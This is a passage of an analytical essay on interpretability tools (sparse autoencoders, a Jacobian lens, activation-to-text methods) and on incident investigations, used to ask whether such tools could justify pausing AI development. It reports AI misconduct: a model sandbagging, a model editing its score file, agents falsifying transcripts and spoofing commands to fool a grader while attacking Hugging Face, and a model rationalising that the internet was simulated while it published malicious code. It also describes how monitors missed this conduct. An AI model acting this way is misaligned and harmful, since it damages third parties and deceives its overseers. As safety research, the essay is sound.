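A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a dictionary of features without requiring them to choose a question in advance. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most, and check a label by changing the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this check on a model that withheld answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

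That is strong evidence for their explanation. But they could switch the behaviour on and off with a sentence, and they already knew the right answers. A developer who suspects a model of sandbagging on a dangerous task may have neither advantage.

Dictionaries also miss things. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, a practical test that included messages unlike those in the training data. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A probe can use any direction in the activations, while a detector built on a dictionary can use only the features in the dictionary.

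Circuit tracing connects features into an account of how a model reached a particular answer, which can help to tell a lie from a mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

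The trace showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A developer would probably respond differently to this than to a planned lie. But a single trace covers very little of a model. In 2025, Amodei expected a model to contain millions of interacting circuits, and researchers had found a small number of them by hand.

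### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that lists the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them. Researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. Leaving out a scaling step, they then calculate

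word scores = U × J × activations,

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are the reading. The averaging removes what is peculiar to any one prompt and leaves the general tendency of those activations to lead to a word. After the matrix has been worked out once, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so developers can use the lens on a large scale.

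Researchers check a reading of a model's internals by replacing the pattern for one word with the pattern for another and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the reading, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered four questions about France. It gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan, so all four answers drew on the same representation.

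The lens has also picked up misconduct. During testing before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the reading as the model typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, even though the code could look unremarkable. No such words appeared in an unmodified model's readings.

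The lens covers only part of what a model does, though. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these patterns. Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, and its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the patterns the lens reads.

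That matters for safety because a model might also become well practised at misbehaving. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper on the lens, warns that a misaligned behaviour could be reinforced until it runs automatically, and stops short of calling the lens sufficient for monitoring. It lists other limits too:

- The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words.
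- It doesn't show how concepts relate. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves the connection to the reader.
- Readings from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense to anybody.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced noise in the lens's readings by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a separate matrix for each and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. In their tests, the improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

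### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words is hard to interpret, so researchers would rather have sentences. *LatentQA* describes an earlier method of training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, but the training needs examples with known answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this requirement by using two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which should be impossible if the text leaves out too much.

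They measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. After initial training on summaries, the pairs scored 0.3–0.4, and they later reached 0.6–0.8. So even the best texts left out about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

A text can score well because it is useful for reconstruction, even if it isn't true. Some texts wrongly say that a prompt contained certain phrases. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the prompt, but they have nothing comparable to check claims about the model's reasoning against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred at several neighbouring points. They treat the texts as a source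 of hypotheses and look for independent evidence.

This worked well when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker recurred in the texts long before the model switched languages. That helped the researchers find faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

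The method also finds suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Measured awareness also fell, as expected, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. But these percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious. In a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly written, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long reply.

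Reading every point in a transcript would take a lot of compute, because the method generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations. This becomes impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens. An agent can easily produce more than that in a day's work, so someone has to choose which points to read.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given text, and that the method may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. This is a good reason not to halt a model because of one unconfirmed sentence, but a weaker objection to using the sentences as leads, as in the Russian case.

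### Finding a planted aim

All these examples concern particular answers, but a pause rule would need a tool that can identify a model's goals. The best-known test of whether this can be done is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up in 2025.

Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim in two stages. They first trained it on texts that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences from the list that they had not rewarded, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing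 reward models.

Four teams looked for the aim without knowing what it was. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. According to Amodei, interpretability helped some of the successful teams.

Later experiments made this look less impressive. When AI agents played the auditor, a sparse autoencoder helped them only if its training data contained the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating data. In a real case, that data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible for the model's behavior.

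Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again in 2026 without access to the training data. Their auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use tools. The agent found the underlying aim in 12–15% of attempts with the method that turns activations into text, and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the aim that connected them.

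This is real progress, since the agent read the aim from the model itself. But it still failed at least 85% of the time, and several features of the experiment made the task easier than a real audit:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for this aim. At a later layer, the texts mentioned individual quirks but never the aim.
- The agent's instructions asked for the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it knew there was something to find.
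- The game had no healthy model in it, so the results don't show how often the agent would have accused one.

The agent's expectations also mattered when it had data. It did better with only the first-stage texts than with the data from every stage. With all the data, it assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there, although the invented study was in the first-stage texts.

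### What a clean scan is worth

To measure how often a tool catches faults, researchers need models they already know are faulty, and nearly all of those have planted faults. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, because intensive training on one odd aim could leave an unusually clear trace and because the people choosing the tools have some idea what to look for. Natural faults would make a better test, but researchers know only about the ones somebody has already caught, so they don't know how often the tools would catch the rest.

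Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault, and that a scan detects 80% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. For every 1,000 models, the scan will flag 80 faulty ones and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 64% chance of being faulty (80 out of 125). Of the 875 models it doesn't flag, 20 are faulty, or about 2.3%.

Suppose the 80% detection rate was measured on planted faults, and the scan detects only 30% of natural ones. It would then miss 70 faulty models, and a model with a clean scan would have a 7.6% chance of being faulty. The last row of the table uses a detection rate of 15%, the best result from the 2026 game.

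| Faults the scan detects | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 25% | 9.0% |

In the bottom row, an alarm still raises the chance of a fault from 10% before the scan to more than 20%, while a clean scan hardly changes it. The developer can't tell from a clean scan which row applies.

Researchers can also investigate an alarm. They can read the transcript, suppress the suspicious feature and see whether the behaviour changes, as Goel and colleagues did with the refusal feature. After a clean scan, they can only scan again, perhaps with a different tool. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but "failure to do so tells us little".

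We still learn a little from a clean scan, and we would learn more with a better tool. But on the same assumptions, a clean scan would lower the chance of a fault to one in 1,000 only if the tool detected about 99.1% of faults. By the 3/n rule, researchers would have to test the tool on about 350 faulty models and catch every one to be reasonably sure it was that good. The faults in those models would be planted, so the result might still not apply to natural ones.

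### Two laboratories change their aims

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal was more modest than the "MRI for AI" he expected within five to ten years, but achieving it would have helped considerably with decisions about pausing.

That December, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose problems that matter directly for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with a measurable result. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Henry quotes their objection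 that most older tools "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working as agents and reasoning at length.

Nanda opened his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example that had influenced him, Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5. That experiment produced a result relevant to safety without mapping the model's circuits. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summed up Nanda's position as the view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

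Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey says this was partly because models' reasoning is becoming less readable, and partly because real incidents have created a demand for explanations of what a model was doing and why.

Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models in production. But Lindsey also writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can add alarms to a system that already has other protection, which is the role Nanda gives interpretability in his layered defence, but they can't be the main reason for believing that a model is safe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly states that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are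 poorly understood".

This falls well short of the goal for 2027. Anthropic may have another year if "by 2027" includes that year, but it would also have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded. Claiming that a tool detects *most* problems requires estimating how many it misses, which nobody knows how to do for faults that arise naturally.

### The case for full explanation

Some researchers think the retreat from full explanation is a mistake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if a team judges every project by whether it beats simple methods on a practical task, it will keep the projects that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. A probe that detects reward hacking today might beat those methods and still leave its makers unprepared for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has identified.

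Cammarata adds that full explanation may be more achievable than the field believed. Much of the pessimism came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In InceptionV1, the image model researchers studied most in the field's early years, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the network's design, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

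He thinks that many neurons that still look jumbled started with one function and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it did two unrelated things.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researchers include. Henry notes that the essay's one graph for Kimi K3, the largest model he discusses, shows "a hand-picked slice" and that full audits have not begun.

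If these estimates hold up, they would help with the problem of clean scans. Every tool described above leaves an unknown amount unexamined, whereas an inventory of neurons would at least show how much remained unexplained. In a model with a million such responses, 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000. That still leaves many places where a fault could be, but researchers would know where to look.

However, a model could form a dangerous plan using only well-understood neurons, such as those for passwords, deadlines and supervisors, combined in a way that nobody has traced. Researchers could test whether labelled neurons help detect such plans by giving them to an auditor in the hidden-aim game, withholding the training data and including some models that have no hidden aim.

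## What incident investigations learned with and without internal evidence

Incident investigators have an advantage over auditors of a new model because they already know which behaviour they have to explain. If evidence from a model's internals can change a verdict anywhere, it should be able to do so here. In 2026, investigators studied one major incident without such evidence and used some in studying several smaller ones.

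### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

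About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. Agents also used the service to reach the internet, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login details they had found online and flaws in the company's systems to run their own code on its servers and copy private data between July 11 and 13.

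*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool a scoring program. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. But they believed the program would read their transcripts, the records of what they wrote and did, and fail them for not using the specified flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings without attacking Hugging Face.

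### Six days with the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. The agents' reasoning was often frank. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

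Getting more transcripts changed the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set, and they learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The agents had found ways to insert false output and, later, to display one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. The cases they found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes.

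OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the logs are separate from those transcripts.

Neither account of the agents' behaviour used activations. Wijk and colleagues relied on messages, transcripts and interviews with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from the incident and from earlier training. The investigators couldn't query the internal research model that had powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This made the model safer, but it also meant that nobody could test how it behaved in different situations or run the saved transcripts through it to recompute its activations.

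Several questions about motive therefore stayed open:

- **What the agents mainly wanted.** OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.
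- **Why they made sacrifices for one another.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain their cooperation, but testing this was outside the investigation's scope.
- **Whether they would have done worse.** The investigation did not cover what the agents would have been willing to do in other circumstances.

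Investigators could make progress on all three without reading activations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the situation and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online posting of the report, objected that this method "would fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together.

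That objection only slightly weakens the account of the attack itself, which matches Hugging Face's own records in important respects. It is more serious for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on both the agents' written reasoning and another model's reading of it. Internal evidence would have been most useful for checking this finding.

### Anthropic revises its first verdict

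On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In its fuller assessment in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

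Behavioural experiments provided most of the support for the new verdict. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time. It could recognise the evidence, but in context it explained it away or ignored it.

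The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

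These experiments show that the model's doubts did little to restrain it, but not whether it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. If it did, it needs better judgement. If it knew better, people can't rely on its written reasoning in other situations either.

### What the activations added

Anthropic investigated this using the method that turns activations into text and a "template lens", which measures how closely activations resemble those that usually precede a given word.

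Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated while reasoning about 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the text produced from its activations indicated that the environment was real. When the model called the environment simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar passages. Both results conflict with the certainty the model expressed.

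Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal beliefs. That caution seems right, since the first method can produce false information. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for a model in a genuine simulation, so it is unclear how many of the 44 readings could be false alarms.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about its situation at many points in the transcript. Of the answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 4% had activation texts that repeatedly described it as rationalising. But a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" might only describe what the model was writing, which was an argument for continuing.

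For a second incident, which involved an unreleased research model, Anthropic had a better comparison. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack real targets but then continued with its task. The researchers found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of these, and none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference is weak evidence if the comparison used only the other 15 answers to that question in which the model said it wouldn't proceed, because even if signs of rationalisation were just as common there, the chance of finding none would be about 48%.

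The internal evidence was also somewhat reassuring. Apart from one point in the original transcript, it showed no sign that the model had deliberately hidden doubts. This fits the model's behaviour, as it had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and admitted its bias when researchers asked.

Anthropic's conclusion about the third incident didn't depend on activations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's site fell from 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

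Overall, Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than activations or replays, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This ranking is uncomfortable because trusting the model's written reasoning led to the mistake in July.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the September assessment doesn't cover AISI's incident with Mythos 5, in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately. Behavioural evidence from AISI's own simulations of the incident, described earlier, was enough to show that the model's reasoning was often invalid.

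### What the decisions depended on

OpenAI was able to halt work without first settling the agents' motives. It stopped ExploitGym on July 20, the day it found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face. By July 25, four days before the outside investigators arrived, it had stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it.

An earlier decision to continue testing had worse consequences. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on June 27 about agents probing its internal network, but staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the shared software service. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The events that led to the attack began the next day. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response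 did not know how significant it was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals, all of them behavioural, could have triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them before its investigation was complete. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company introduced new rules for testers and changes to containment and monitoring when it lifted the suspension. Anthropic's assessment doesn't attribute the decision to resume testing, or any other decision, to the activation readings.

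Comparing versions of a model produced the finding most useful for preventing a repeat. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a task was legitimately blocked, and another without them. It released the version without the exercises because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, although it hasn't found a single root cause.

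Doubts about a model's sincerity matter for monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI responded to its own incident partly by examining chains of thought much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is also watching agents' tools and actions more closely. Anthropic's result suggests that a monitor should sometimes judge tools and actions without seeing the model's explanation.

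Internal evidence might also have helped with decisions about related models. On July 19, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model used material left from the earlier attack to regain control of the shared service. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI points out that the two had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a reason to expect them to behave differently, but it doesn't show that Astra lacked the same inclinations. Comparing the two models' internals could have provided separate evidence, if the tools were reliable enough.

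Only one of these inquiries reported activation evidence, and Anthropic ran it on its own models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of what the model wrote and did, but they would need access to the model to check the activation readings. The Hugging Face investigation was more independent, although OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents too, initially for eight weeks, with access to a wider range of transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

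## Whether a pause would produce the missing understanding

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and they left open several questions about the agents' motives. With more time and a working copy of the model, they might have answered some of these. People who want to delay AI development are similarly betting that more time would let researchers across the field learn what they need to know.

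In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea made little sense at the time, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so in his view, slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now calls models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

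The comparison with bacteria slightly understates how useful older models are for research. Researchers developed feature dictionaries and circuit tracing on models much weaker than those of 2026. But nobody in 2023 could have studied a thousand agents organising an attack, or a model that solves competition problems without writing out any steps. Extra research time is more useful once models show the faults that researchers need to understand.

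### A year or two, or many years

In a 2025 essay, Amodei bet that an "MRI for AI" would arrive between 2030 and 2035. He also thought very powerful AI might come in 2026 or 2027. A delay of one or two years would move that to between 2027 and 2029, before the earliest date for the scan. Yet he argued in the same essay that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether a scan that "essentially works" exists in time. On his figures, that requires powerful AI to come later than he feared or the research to go faster than he bet. He had some reason to hope for fast research, because researchers could by then trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, which nobody could do a year earlier. But two leading teams have since turned away from explaining whole models, which makes 2030 look early.

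Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up safety research.

Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different things, and a distinction from Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* helps to separate them. Carlsmith lists three factors that make AI development safer:

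- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

A pause is a form of restraint, and it produces understanding only if people use it to improve safety and risk evaluation. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two is mainly about safety progress, while his proposed "MRI" for models is a tool for risk evaluation. Lifland's "high confidence" requires both. A developer could therefore make its models much safer during a one-year pause and still be unable to show that it had. The risk would be lower, as Amodei expects, but the developer would not have met a restart condition that requires evidence about the model's aims.

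### What holds the research back

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that researchers need better models more than they need time. It treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier "pause", when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments, with poor results, according to the essay. It warns that another pause would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker models.

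That history shows that researchers need models to study, but not that they need new ones every few months. A pause in late 2026 would leave them with the models available then, which still offer plenty to study. It would also stop newer models from replacing them, which matters because a method that works on one model may work poorly on another. OpenAI's monitor for hidden sandbagging, for example, worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol but poorly on Astra. During a pause, a method that works on the best available model in March should still work on the best available model in September.

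A company that paused alone would eventually be studying outdated models unless its rivals gave it access to theirs. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on how Anthropic's safety work might succeed, says this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Anthropic could lose most of its chance to contribute after a failed training run or a missed breakthrough. If every company paused, none would fall behind in this way.

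The terms of a pause can also deny researchers the model most useful to study, as happened when OpenAI encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Alaga and Schuett's scheme does include a step in which researchers analyse the dangerous capabilities before work resumes. Those researchers need supervised access to the model that crossed the threshold, even if nobody else may use it.

Computing power is easier to supply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that safety research can continue during a pause in capability research while the stock of chips keeps growing. If that stock doubled every six months, it would quadruple in a year. Safety research could also get a larger share of it. Gan cites a week in 2026 when safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power. However, Amodei wrote in 2025 that people can study many parts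 of interpretability without huge resources, so quadrupling the chips would not quadruple progress. The extra chips would help most with methods that need a lot of computing power, such as turning the activations from a long transcript into text.

Companies can also move staff to safety projects, as Anthropic has done, though some of those staff will need time to learn the field. Over several years, a pause might attract many more people from outside, because a company that could show its next model was safe would be allowed to sell it.

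Ideas are the hardest to plan for. In an August 2026 debate, published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the safety organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, an ordinary pause would only postpone the danger. The long global pause that Alexander supports addresses this in an unusual way, by including research on making people more intelligent.

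### Letting AI systems do the research

Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, and wants AI systems to do much of the work. The AI systems would still need time, but they could make a short pause much more productive. If they did safety research ten times as fast as people do, six months of research would equal five years at the human rate, and Amodei's extra year or two might be enough.

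AI systems already do part of the work of understanding models. They label features, and they act as auditors in Anthropic's game of finding a model's hidden aim. But a developer that used a model to check whether its models are honest would be relying on that model's own honesty.

Whether an AI can be trusted matters less when people can check its work. For example, researchers can test an AI system's label for a feature by changing the feature. Gan had Claude derive and check the algebra for his economic model and write the simulation code, then checked the output himself. But nobody can check the statement "this model has no hidden aim" in the same way. Researchers can score an AI auditor on models with planted aims, but a misaligned auditor could find all of those and still hide a real one. An older, weaker model may be a more trustworthy auditor, but it will also miss more. AI is therefore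 likely to speed up the invention of tools more than it speeds up reaching a trustworthy verdict on a new model.

Some people would wait for human-level AI before pausing, so that it can help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replies that an AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because improvements in capability are easier to measure. If someone in a garage could then do work that used to require a team of PhDs, inspectors would find it much harder to catch violations. The potential profits would also be harder to give up. Dickens concedes that mass job losses might turn the public against AI and make a pause easier. These arguments count against delaying a pause, but they are weaker against using AI for safety research during one, as long as someone can stop the same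 systems from doing capability work.

### Gan's model

Li Gan's 2026 model puts numbers on how computing power might turn into safety. It follows one company for 18 months, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts. At first, the company spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. In simplified form, the danger in any month is

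(danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S).

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by about 0.69, all later danger is halved. Knowledge grows at a speed of

½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%),

where 1 is the normal speed. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so a company has to quadruple its safety share to double it.

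In the main comparison, a regulator lets the company divert 11.5% of its customers' services to safety during those 18 months. If the company spread the change evenly, safety's share could rise to 14.8%, with customers getting 35% and capability research still getting 50%. By the formula, learning would then be about 36% faster. When the company puts more of the extra effort into the early months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower. In both cases, the cumulative hazard over the period falls by about half.

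The model assumes that research time makes AI safe, so this result is not evidence that it does. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 40% was for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), says the same inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

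Other assumptions also favour an optimistic result. The baseline assumes that knowledge never goes out of date or loses value as models become stronger, which MIRI's drafters doubt. It also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable system exists, that the company has no rivals that respond to its actions, and that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips. Gan varies some of these assumptions, but no version of the model can establish how much people would learn from a year of alignment research.

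The model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is more useful for thinking about when to pause. A pause doesn't remove the danger of running existing AI models, which is greater the more capable they are. In one exercise in the paper, a 12-month pause reduced the chance of catastrophe only if it began before about month 13 of 18.

### Hardware, investors and rivals

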